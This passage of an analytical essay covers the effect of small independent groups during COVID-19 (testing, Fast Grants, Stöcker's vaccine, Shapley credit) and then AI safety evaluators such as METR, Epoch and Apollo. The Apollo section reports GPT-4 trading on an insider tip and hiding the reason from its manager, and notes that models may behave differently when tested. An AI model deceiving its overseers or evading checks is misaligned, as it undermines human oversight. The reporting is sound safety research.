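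Doerr and Wagner point out that consent need not have been an obstacle, because American research rules exempt public health work. State officials could have classified the testing that way but did not, though this would not have solved the problem of uncertified laboratories. Chu's team was right, but other researchers could be just as confident and wrong. Doerr and Wagner are also uneasy about researchers deciding for themselves when an emergency overrides the rules, since health officials are at least politically accountable.

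### Home swabs, stopped and restarted

On 23 March the team and the county health department launched the Seattle Coronavirus Assessment Network (SCAN), which let people swab themselves at home and send in the sample. SCAN began applying for an EUA the same day. Public Health Insider's *Greater Seattle Coronavirus Assessment Network (SCAN) resumes COVID-19 testing* (2020) reports that SCAN had tested 12,482 samples by 9 May and found 102 infections, 87% of them in people who had not sought care in person.

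The state had authorized SCAN's test, but on 12 May the FDA told SCAN to stop because returning results from self-collected swabs required a separate federal authorization. SCAN restarted on 10 June, while the FDA was still reviewing its application, by becoming a research study overseen by an ethics committee (IRB). The swabs, laboratory and test stayed the same, but participants had to sign a longer consent form. People whose swabs were waiting when the halt began never got their results, because the IRB could not approve those tests retroactively.

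At its earlier pace, SCAN would have tested about 7,500 more samples during the halt and found about 60 infections, or fewer because the virus was receding. That is a small loss in a county of over two million people, but the halt seems to have had no benefit. The team had already compared more than 100 of its results with those of other laboratories, and all matched.

### One authorization for many laboratories

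Yale's SalivaDirect had a much easier time with the FDA. The test used saliva instead of a nasal swab and skipped a processing step that required scarce supplies. Its developers could not get timely money from Yale's School of Public Health, according to a16z, and Fast Grants helped pay for the work. The National Basketball Association and its players' union also gave more than $500,000, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *FDA issues EUA for NBA-funded COVID-19 saliva test*.

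The FDA authorized SalivaDirect on 15 August 2020, 11 days after the team posted its supporting study. The research probably took much longer than the review.

The team then gave the protocol away. Heidt reports in *FDA Approves New Saliva-Based COVID-19 Test* that other qualified laboratories could work under Yale's authorization, buy the ingredients from several suppliers and offer the test for as little as $10. Within days the researchers had hundreds of requests, according to Yale Daily News' *Automation, pooling could come next for SalivaDirect as research team juggles authorization*.

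### Ethics committees and the missing drug trials

The Fast Grants founders hoped to find a COVID-19 treatment among the roughly 1,800 drugs the FDA had already approved. More than a year into the pandemic, researchers had completed American trials of only ten COVID-19 drugs. The founders don't say how many trials they funded or how long each institutional review board took.

Some American universities started trials quickly. The University of Minnesota's trial of hydroxychloroquine for people exposed to the virus began enrolling on 17 March 2020, three weeks before Fast Grants opened. Fast Grants' founders also concede that recruiting patients and running a trial in the US is slow and expensive even after approval.

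Approval also did not guarantee a useful trial. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA found in 2021 that only about 5% of the treatment groups in COVID-19 drug trials belonged to randomized trials big enough to give a clear answer. Faster IRB approval would have let more of Fast Grants' trials start, but doctors might have learned very little from many small trials competing for the same patients. Platform trials such as TOGETHER and RECOVERY helped with both approval delays and small trial sizes.

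### Vaccines without a licence

Winfried Stöcker, a German doctor who had made a fortune from a medical testing company, developed a COVID-19 vaccine in his own laboratory in March 2020. He tried it on himself, and later on relatives and employees. *Case study* (NunoSempere, 2024) quotes Stöcker's account of asking the head of Germany's vaccine regulator to approve a study that September, after five immunizations in his own family. Stöcker believed he could have safely immunized the whole country within six months. Five people are far too few to show that the vaccine was safe, because a side effect that affects one person in ten has a 59% chance of appearing in none of them.

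In November 2021 more than 50 people reportedly received the vaccine at an airport Stöcker owned in Lübeck before the authorities stopped the event. A court fined him €250,000 in 2024, more than prosecutors had asked for, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Euroimmun's founder Stöcker faces a fine of 250,000 euros*. The regional court then acquitted him, reasoning that he had not put the vaccine on the market because doctors got filled syringes for immediate use rather than a stock to distribute (Particle.news' *Lübeck Court Acquits Stöcker in Case Over Unauthorized 2021 COVID Vaccinations*). In October 2026 a higher court overturned the acquittal and sent the case back, as n-tv's *Impfaktion am Lübecker Flughafen* (2026) reports.

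NunoSempere suspects that the vaccine was a good one and that using a cheap vaccine early would have been better than letting people catch the virus, but admits not understanding many of the technical details. This argument is much stronger for 2020 than for November 2021, when Germans could get authorized vaccines free. Even in 2020, Stöcker mainly needed a trial. He later boasted of 100,000 vaccinations, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell from them how well the vaccine worked.

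The Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative (RaDVaC), a group of scientists based mainly around Boston, tried to stay outside the licensing system by sharing information instead of selling a product. Its members took their own experimental vaccine in 2020 and published the design. Some legal scholars argued that self-experimentation does not automatically escape FDA rules or ethics review. The members could act without waiting for approval, but they never ran a trial that could show whether the vaccine prevented illness, so other people had little reason to rely on it.

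### What happened when the FDA said yes

The regulators' best evidence for caution comes from antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection. On 16 March 2020 the FDA let companies sell these tests without its review if they checked the tests themselves and notified the agency. Within two weeks 37 manufacturers had said they would sell tests under this policy, and by the end of April 164 had, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws 2020's open-door policy for COVID-19 antibody tests*.

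Shah and Shuren explain in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that the agency had thought this safe because doctors were not supposed to use the tests to diagnose current infections, and only certified laboratories were supposed to run them. But some sellers falsely claimed FDA approval or promoted their tests for home use, and government scientists found that a worrying number performed badly.

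Antibody tests, like rapid tests, can produce more false positives than true positives when few people have been infected. People who get a false positive may think they are immune and stop taking precautions.

In May the FDA began requiring antibody test manufacturers to apply for EUAs. It later dropped 225 tests and sent warning letters to 15 companies, according to Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests*. Senior FDA officials Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel afterwards called the March policy of allowing sales without review "flawed" and wrote that they would not allow such sales again. According to MedTech Dive, they also blamed government officials who had promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy.

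The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the FDA agreed to consider every EUA request for a COVID-19 test and received a record number, many of them low-quality and from inexperienced developers. This openness also meant that a small group with a good test had to compete with all of them for reviewers' attention.

With vaccines, the FDA also had to worry about public trust. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of American adults willing to be vaccinated fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September. If a hasty authorization had put off another 5% of adults, nearly 13 million more people would have been unwilling to get the vaccine. But caution also did harm, because thousands of Americans were dying of COVID-19 every day during the three weeks the FDA took to authorize Pfizer's vaccine after the company applied.

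### If permission had been immediate

For each pandemic effort, what would have changed if the group had received permission as soon as it needed it? Most of the answers are estimates.

| Effort | Permission needed | Effect of getting it immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle Flu Study and SCAN | To test stored and home-collected swabs | Large locally: earlier warning and no gaps in tracking |
| Cheap home antigen tests | To sell them without a prescription | Potentially large: tests on sale before the winter of 2020–21, if makers could produce enough |
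| SalivaDirect | EUA | A few weeks at most |
| Fast Grants' US drug trials | Ethics review | More trials, though perhaps too small to be useful |
| Fast Grants' laboratory research | University safety approval in some cases | Small: money was usually the obstacle |
| Fluvoxamine | EUA | Small: doctors could already prescribe it |
| 1Day Sooner's challenge trials | Ethics approval, and FDA acceptance of the results | Vaccines a month or two earlier at best |
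| Alvea | Approval for a trial in South Africa | Small: the booster would still have shown no clear rise in antibodies |
| Stöcker and RaDVaC | Approval for trials and public use | Perhaps a useful trial, or many people relying on an unproven vaccine |
| Open-source ventilators | EUA or a foreign equivalent | Small: hospitals turned out to need few of them |
| Home-made protective equipment | Certification for masks and gowns, but little for visors | More masks and gowns, of less certain quality |
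| microCOVID, the COVID Tracking Project and VaccinateCA | None | None |
| Mask campaigners | None, though they wanted new official advice | None |
| Hydroxychloroquine | EUA for the government's stockpile | Harmful: the FDA had already said yes too quickly |
| Ivermectin | None | None |

Permission mattered most for tests because they were ready early and their results lost value within days. A vaccine takes months to develop and manufacture, so a few weeks of review make up a smaller part of the wait.

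The table favors the thesis in one respect, because it considers permission for each group separately. A regulator in March 2020 could not know which applicants would turn out like Chu's team and which like the worst sellers of antibody tests, and approving them all at once would have helped both kinds.

### What has changed since

The biggest legal change concerns tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself. FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19* describes HHS's August 2020 announcement that laboratories did not need EUAs for these tests. HHS withdrew that policy in November 2021. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to regulate most such tests as medical devices. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, holding that the agency had no such power, and the FDA formally withdrew it that September.

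In the next pandemic, a certified hospital laboratory could therefore probably start using its own test without waiting for the FDA. The ruling would not have helped the Seattle Flu Study, whose laboratories lacked certification, and it might not have helped SCAN, because the FDA still regulates kits for collecting samples at home. It also doesn't exempt companies that sell test kits, and those companies were the main source of problems with antibody tests.

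Regulators also have a better way to tell good tests from bad ones. In 2020 the National Cancer Institute began checking antibody tests for the FDA, the first time the federal government had evaluated tests itself to inform authorizations, according to RAPS's *CDER officials dissect early pandemic test guidance*. NIH started a similar programme for home antigen tests in October 2021. If such a programme is running when the next virus appears, the FDA could quickly assess an unknown developer's test without relying on the developer's own data. In 2022 the FDA accepted the inspector general's advice to prepare application templates for new pathogens and to set up a formal way to communicate with laboratories in an emergency.

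Ethics review has changed more slowly. In 2022 the FDA proposed that American trials at several sites should normally use a single IRB. In Britain, rules that took effect in April 2026 wrote into law a combined review by the drug regulator and an ethics committee, with one application and one decision. Neither measure covers the university safety offices that, according to Fast Grants' founders, were often slow to approve laboratory work.

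## How much difference the small actors made

Faster permission would have greatly helped only a few of the outside groups. Working out what each group changed under the rules it faced is harder. Nobody can observe the pandemic that would have happened without the group, so an estimate has to combine several smaller guesses:

> Expected benefit = (chance that the actor was decisive × time gained × benefit per unit of time) − harm − value of what the same people would otherwise have done

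An actor was decisive if the change would have come later, or never, without it. The first three numbers are multiplied together, so overestimating each by a factor of two makes the answer eight times too high.

If any of the three is close to zero, so is the benefit. Alvea gained a lot of time, but its vaccine produced no clear rise in antibodies, so each day gained was worth very little. 1Day Sooner's campaign gained no time, though each day would have been worth a great deal. New York got its emergency ventilators within weeks, but by then its hospitals already had enough machines.

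When estimating how much difference volunteers made, it is easy to forget to subtract the useful work they would otherwise have done. Jan Kulveit, for example, gave up a year of research to run Epidemic Forecasting.

### Fast Grants, with and without the recipients' word

In the Fast Grants founders' survey, 64% of recipients said their work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. *COVID 'Fast Grants' sped up pandemic science* (2021), a news story in *Nature*, reports 67% rather than 64%, and says the survey covered 80 recipients, fewer than a third of all recipients.

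The 64% is best treated as an upper bound, because a scientist with no other funding in April 2020 could not know whether some would have come by September. Applying the survey's percentages to all 260 grants gives 166 projects that would never have happened without the grants and 83 that gained a few months.

We can add these together by assuming that a finding about COVID-19 stayed useful for 18 months. A project that would otherwise never have happened then counts as 18 months gained, and "a few months" can count as three.

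| Assumption about the 166 projects | Months gained, all projects | Cost per month gained |
|---|---|---|
| None would have found other money | 3,240 | $15,000 |
| 80% would have found it after six months, the rest never | 1,640 | $30,000 |
| All would have found it after three months | 750 | $67,000 |

The middle row is closest to the founders' own view that most projects would have found money eventually. It also fits the dates in the Institute for Progress's *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023). NIH's pandemic grants peaked in September 2020, five months after Fast Grants opened, while the National Science Foundation's (NSF) peaked in May. The NSF made more than 800 pandemic grants in 2020, worth $140 million, nearly three times what Fast Grants raised. But it doesn't normally fund medical research, so many Fast Grants recipients could not have relied on it.

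Some laboratories could also draw on grants awarded before the pandemic. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research* (2021) found that grants from before 2020 appeared disproportionately often in papers on COVID-related subjects. According to Technopolis, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) let researchers redirect 376 existing awards, worth more than £147 million.

The table assumes that the recipients outside the survey gained as much as those in it. If they gained half as much, the middle figure falls by about a third, to 1,070 months.

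These are months of research, and most research changes little. The Good Science Project reported that roughly one in ten of the National Science Foundation's quick grants succeeded. If the same share of the months in the middle row mattered, Fast Grants paid about $305,000 for each month that did. That is good value if the month brings forward a treatment that saves dozens of lives, but not if it brings forward a paper that nobody uses. Fluvoxamine is the best candidate for such a treatment, and it is still unclear whether it works.

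### One policy change, several claimants

A campaign's effect is harder to judge because several groups usually push for the same decision. For example, the CDC advised people to wear masks in April 2020, and on generous assumptions, getting that advice two weeks early saved about 1,700 lives. Zeynep Tufekci, the Masks4All group and CDC officials who already favoured masks could all claim some credit, but how much each deserves depends on how their efforts combined.

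The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is one way to divide the credit. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) prefers it to simple counterfactuals when several actors are involved. Each actor's share is the average of what it adds when the three join the effort one at a time, taken over all six possible orders.

| How the change came about | Lives lost if one participant is removed | Shapley share |
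|---|---|---|
| All three were needed | 1,700 for each | 567 each |
| Any one of them would have been enough | 0 for each | 567 each |
| The officials were needed, plus either campaigner | 1,700 for the officials, 0 for each campaigner | 1,133 for the officials, 283 for each campaigner |

In the first row, each participant can truthfully say that 1,700 people would have died without it, and the three claims add up to 5,100 lives. In the second row, no single participant was necessary, so the claims add up to zero. Shapley shares always add up to the actual total, which avoids counting the same benefit twice. *Shapley values an introductory example* gives this as their main advantage.

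Shapley values are less useful for deciding what to fund next. Suppose a campaign will save ten lives and has a donor who is certain to pay for all of it. A second donor who covers the same bill adds nothing, but Shapley values would credit that donor with five lives. The second donor would do more good by saving one life through a project with no other backer.

For Tufekci alone, the chain gives a very wide range. The low, middle and high figures here are rough judgments:

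| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that her essay was decisive | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Days gained | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Share of infections that masks prevented | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Lives saved per day, at 2,000 deaths a day | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| Expected lives saved | 6 | 105 | 840 |

The middle estimate is about 100 lives, one-sixteenth of 1,700, although none of its inputs is especially pessimistic. Saving that many lives would still be remarkable for a newspaper essay. The figures for Masks4All should be lower, because its article appeared when the CDC was about to announce its review.

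### Why the stories lean towards success

Most of the information about these groups comes from the groups themselves or the people they helped. Recipients have good reason to be grateful, and they usually remember when nobody else would pay. Borthwick reports that Jonathan Maguire, the Toronto paediatrician who got his Fast Grant in two weeks, later won money for the same study from Canada's public health research funder. Without the Fast Grant, he might just have started later, though his early start may have helped him win the public money.

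Failed projects are also written about less. Most of the American drug trials that Fast Grants funded never began, but the Audacious Project's page *Fast Grants*, which promoted the scheme to donors, highlighted a trial at Johns Hopkins that began within two months of its grant.

Studies of scientists show how this can mislead. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind* analyzed more than 100,000 funding applications. Scientists whose first application had narrowly failed seemed to do better work by the time they applied again than those who had narrowly succeeded. The researchers thought it more likely that rejected scientists whose work was going badly had not applied again than that rejection had made the others stronger.

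Judging these efforts by their results can give them too little credit or too much. According to IFP, finishing vaccine research a month sooner could have saved tens of thousands of lives. If the number was 30,000, and 1Day Sooner's campaign had one chance in 1,000 in April 2020 of gaining that month, the expected benefit was 30 lives, at a cost of about $57,000 each. The campaign's failure is only weak evidence that it was a bad bet, because at those odds it would almost always fail. Conversely, anyone judging Fast Grants in January 2022, before the later fluvoxamine trials, would probably have given it too much credit.

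Large funders can also claim too much. Technopolis estimated that reopening schools and businesses sooner was worth over £1.7 trillion to Britain. If 1% of that came from UKRI's research, the research was worth £17 billion, and even 0.1% would be £1.7 billion, about five times what UKRI had spent. But both percentages are assumptions, and at 0.01% the benefit would be £170 million, about half the cost.

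### Comparing winners with losers

Fast Grants could have provided much better evidence of its impact than a survey of winners. Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants, a project of Emergent Ventures against Covid-19, status update* (2020) reported that the program had turned down nearly 4,000 applications in eight days and was putting many other applicants in touch with institutions that might fund them. If someone had called a few hundred of the rejected scientists a year later, the founders would know how many had done the work anyway.

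Decullier, Huot and Chapuis (2014), in *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme*, followed up clinical projects eight to ten years after they were submitted to the scheme. Of the projects the scheme funded, 90% had started, compared with 40% of those it rejected and 23% of those with no declared funding from any source. If the funded projects would otherwise have started at the same rate as the rejected ones, the scheme was decisive for 50 of every 90 funded projects that started, or 56%.

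That figure is not far below the 64% in the Fast Grants survey, but it is probably too high. The scheme presumably chose the better projects, which would have had the best chance of other funding. On the other hand, rejected applicants answered the researchers less often, and those who had never started may have been the least likely to reply.

*Impact of funding on biomedical research* (Decullier and Chapuis, 2006), an earlier study of applications in Lyon, found that 62% of projects with no declared funding had started anyway. Only 40% of those were finished about six years later, compared with 62% of funded projects that had started. So a grant may matter more for finishing a project than for starting it.

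A fairer comparison uses people just above and just below the funding line, whose applications were about equally good. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* compared NIH applicants this way, using applications from 1980 to 2000. A standard grant led to about one extra paper over five years, an increase of 7%. The effect may have been small because scientists who were turned down by NIH found other funders. Funders often keep the records needed for such comparisons private. According to the Good Science Project, NIH refused to give the National Academies its reviewers' scores for an evaluation of two grant programmes.

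Lotteries allow an even fairer comparison between winners and losers. The Health Research Council of New Zealand checks the quality of some applications and then draws lots among those that pass. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared 88 winners and losers over nearly four years. Winners published about 5% fewer papers, but the result is compatible with anything from 33% fewer to 39% more. Bigger samples are now possible. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council and the Volkswagen Foundation among the funders that have used such lotteries. The British Academy received over 1,100 applications in one round, and about 60% usually qualify for its draw.

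Fast Grants had more good applications than money, so it could easily have drawn lots among the borderline ones. Instead, it let the enthusiasm of one or two reviewers be enough to get a project funded. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested a similar idea on 10,625 papers that a computer-science conference had rejected. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer were later cited about as often as papers picked at random, while those with the highest average scores were cited more. Citations are a poor measure of usefulness in a pandemic, but the result is a reason to doubt that a lone enthusiast spots what the other reviewers miss.

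The best evidence of a campaign's effect would be dated internal records. The claim that Tufekci's essay tipped the CDC toward recommending masks depends on what one CDC scientist told a reporter months later. If a draft recommending masks was already circulating on 16 March, the day before her essay, the essay probably sped up the decision very little. The claim would be much stronger if the first draft cited her.

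Small charities can measure their results even in an emergency. GiveDirectly's *Research on our U.S. COVID-19 program found little measurable impact* (2022) describes two randomized trials of its $1,000 payments to poor American households. The trials found few conclusive differences in well-being.

### The cases side by side

None of the pandemic groups has evidence of that quality for its effect on the outcome, so the last two columns below are judgments based on the dates, costs and results of each case.

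| Case | Gap | Cost | Time to first output | What it delivered | Likely counterfactual effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | Quick money for scientists | $50 million | Days to first grants, 8 weeks to TOGETHER's first patient | Over 260 grants | Some research about six months sooner, no change to vaccines | Medium |
| 1Day Sooner | Faster vaccine testing | At most $1.7 million in 2020–21 | A week to a sign-up form | Nearly 40,000 names and a campaign | No earlier vaccine, slight help to British studies | High on vaccines, low on Britain |
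| Alvea | A booster that needs no refrigeration | At least $8.7 million, some of it returned | About 6 months to a trial | A trial with no clear rise in antibodies | None on the pandemic, perhaps some on careers | High on the pandemic |
| microCOVID | Numerical advice on personal risk | Volunteers' time | About 5 months | A calculator and a risk budget | Small, since other calculators existed | Medium |
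| COVID Tracking Project | National testing figures | Volunteers and up to 30 paid contractors | Days | A year of daily data | Testing figures at least 8 weeks sooner | High on timing, low on lives |
| VaccinateCA | Finding available doses | $1.2 million | 1 day | Over 75,000 locations tracked | Tens to hundreds of lives | Low |
| Mask campaigners | Advice to wear masks | Very little | Days | Articles and briefings | CDC advice days or weeks sooner | Low |
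| Rapid-test campaigners | Cheap, frequent home testing | Very little | Weeks | A public case for a different standard | Perhaps earlier over-the-counter sales | Low |
| Open-source ventilators | A feared shortage | Volunteers' time, plus $12 million from New York | 7 days to a prototype | Thousands of machines, mostly unused | Close to none in rich countries | High |
| Home-made protective equipment | A real shortage | Time and materials | Days or weeks | A reported 48 million items | Useful in the first weeks, small later | Medium |
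| Promoters of unproven drugs | A cheap treatment | Almost nothing at first | 15 days from a tweet to an EUA | Mass demand for two drugs | Harmful | High on direction, low on size |

The small actors with the strongest claim to having made a difference are the COVID Tracking Project, VaccinateCA, the visor makers and the TOGETHER drug trial, which Fast Grants paid for. Each supplied something people already wanted and could not get in time. Each also worked through a larger organization, such as Google, a hospital or a network of Brazilian clinics, so it did not have to build its own way of reaching people.

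The projects differed in how much time, money and expertise they needed. A volunteer with a telephone could find a vaccine dose on the first day. The TOGETHER trial needed medical researchers and the largest of the Fast Grants, and it took 16 months to get from its first patient to a published result on fluvoxamine. OpenLung had a prototype in a week and the promoters of hydroxychloroquine influenced national policy in two weeks, but speed was not enough to make either effort valuable.

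### Against the large programmes

One objection is that the small actors' work did not decide how the pandemic went. Vaccines mattered most, and Operation Warp Speed paid for much of their rapid development. Even the Fast Grants founders, writing for a16z, called the program "an excellent and successful example of bold action". The small actors also provided only a minor part of research funding. *Funding Covid-19 research* (2022) cites an OECD estimate that public funders, charities and industry together put $3.8 billion into COVID-19 research. Fast Grants raised about 1.3% of that amount.

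People usually reply that leverage means benefit per dollar. Suppose Warp Speed brought vaccines forward by six months and saved 30,000 lives for each of those months. Its $13 billion would have saved 180,000 people, at about $72,000 each. If VaccinateCA saved only 50 people, it spent $24,000 on each. On these invented numbers, a donor with a million dollars should have chosen VaccinateCA, even though Warp Speed saved 3,600 times as many people. But VaccinateCA could not have used $13 billion, and it could help people find vaccines only because vaccines existed.

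The RECOVERY trial is a counterexample to this reply. Technopolis puts the trial's public funding at £2.1 million and credits its discovery about dexamethasone with saving around a million lives worldwide by March 2021, or roughly £2 per life. That figure holds only if nobody else would have made the discovery in that time. Knowlson and Torgerson's much stricter estimate is that the trial prevented at least 200 British deaths, which puts the cost at no more than £10,500 per life, still less than VaccinateCA's $24,000.

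RECOVERY's £2.1 million grant was about the size of a small actor's budget. The trial could do so much with it because the National Health Service already had the hospitals, staff and patients, and because the figure excludes earlier public investment. A private group with the same money and protocol would first have had to find hospitals willing to take part.

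## Small independent organizations in AI safety

Groups that test AI systems depend on companies for access, much as RECOVERY's researchers depended on hospitals to take part. A handful of firms own the most advanced models and decide who may examine them before release and how much the examiners may publish. Several small organizations have emerged since about 2022 that measure what AI can do, look for dangerous behaviour in particular models and propose rules. Most of their money comes from a few donors.

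The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. Its website lists 27 technical and six operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy team. GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* shows only one tax filing, for 2024. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc* reports revenue of $13.6 million and spending of $8.2 million.

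### Measuring AI by the length of a task

For years, researchers mostly measured AI progress by scores on particular tests. Models often reached the top of a test within a year or two, and a score of 90% gave an employer or an official little idea of what the model could do at work. In March 2025 METR published a measure in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

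1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. The average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task.
3. An AI agent, which is a model with tools for working on a computer, attempts each task six times.
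4. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. This length is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

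A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though agents usually finish several times faster. The agent has an even chance of success on average across such tasks, not on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

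METR originally found that AI models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years, according to METR's *Why donate?*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on METR's earlier chart at four months, which probably reflects the faster progress of recent models. Horizons slightly more than triple in a year at the seven-month rate, but grow eightfold at the four-month rate. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that the models were also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks. METR had considered measurements above 16 hours on the old tasks unreliable.

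Forecasters rely heavily on this work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. A Google DeepMind engineer said it was many people's introduction to the case that AI would be a big deal.

Other researchers have checked the statistics, and the trend has held up better than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers took. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift each horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a task that takes people 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that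 takes two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. OpenAI and Google now publish some data on how their models perform on their own employees' tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at an 80% success rate. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. When Naam matched the models, the gap fell to 33-fold. Critics replied that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. Naam was also extrapolating to where METR had no measurements, but a 33-fold gap is too large for these objections to explain easily.

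METR had warned from the start that its tasks were cleaner than most jobs. In its November update, it added some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful, though the newest models did much better than those from a year earlier.

AI companies would probably have produced something like METR's time horizons eventually, since OpenAI published its internal figures in November 2026. METR published its own about 20 months earlier, and anyone could compare its results across companies. But METR can't keep up with every release. One evaluation takes at least a week or two, and in May 2026 METR still hadn't published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

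### Epoch AI and its main donor

Epoch AI collects data on the computing power, money and electricity that go into AI, and combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability. It started in April 2022 and early on had 13 people, equivalent to nine full-time staff, and a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

Epoch AI keeps a company-neutral record of AI capabilities that would be tedious for a newspaper to maintain and awkward for an AI company to publish about its rivals. For example, its paper *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures and found a clear acceleration around the 2024 release of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. It cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

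Stanford's AI Index, a widely read annual report, worked with Epoch on the cost of developing AI, and the EU's AI Office and the British government have consulted Epoch. Epoch AI (2026) counted over a hundred publications in 2025. These facts show that people use Epoch's data, but as with the COVID Tracking Project, it is hard to find a decision that would have been different without it.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations since 2022 whose stated amounts total about $50.1 million. Nearly 96% of that money came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch has also done paid work for companies whose progress it measures, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

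Funding from OpenAI has already caused trouble for Epoch once. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying. Epoch apologized for not being more open, and its list of funders is now unusually detailed.

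### Getting inside the companies

Independent evaluators, organizations that test companies' models or safety practices, used to get very little access. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post, many people in AI safety wrongly believed that METR had continuing arrangements to test models before release.

Apollo Research, founded in Britain in 2023, became known without any such arrangement. It studies "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its users don't share. For the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, Apollo's staff put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated investment firm's trades and gave it an illegal insider tip. Under pressure to make money, the model sometimes traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Apollo Research (2024) notes that experts and major news outlets cited the demonstration. It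 showed that such deception was possible, but in an artificial scenario that the researchers had built to provoke it.

Testing a finished model also misses many risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model could do damage inside the company developing it long before release, and that much of the risk depends on that company's controls. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Apollo and METR therefore want to place staff inside AI companies.

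In 2026, small independent organizations began to get access inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models as part of a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. OpenAI also let staff from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, review how it monitors its own AI agents. The results were published in October, according to METR's *Updates*. That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team.

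The terms have varied a good deal, even at one company:

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, under older terms | The company's internal report on risks from misaligned AI | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| METR at Anthropic, review of AI-driven research, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |
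| Apollo at OpenAI, four months from November 2026 | Training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

The first row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The newer terms look better for METR, yet they led to far more redaction. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic did this to avoid helping its competitors. This is a predictable result of deeper access, because more of what an evaluator sees is then secret.

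METR could still publish its conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by changing their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected AI to be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. Even the one who expected the fastest progress had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their new forecasts put a lot of weight on one small group's judgment of evidence the forecasters could not see.

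Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced on 16 November that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI and look for signs that models subvert the company's controls. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps too much for it to produce a definite finding. Apollo could say this publicly because it had insisted on the right to describe the limits on its work, but it had no power to loosen them.

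### From a small team's proposal to a California law

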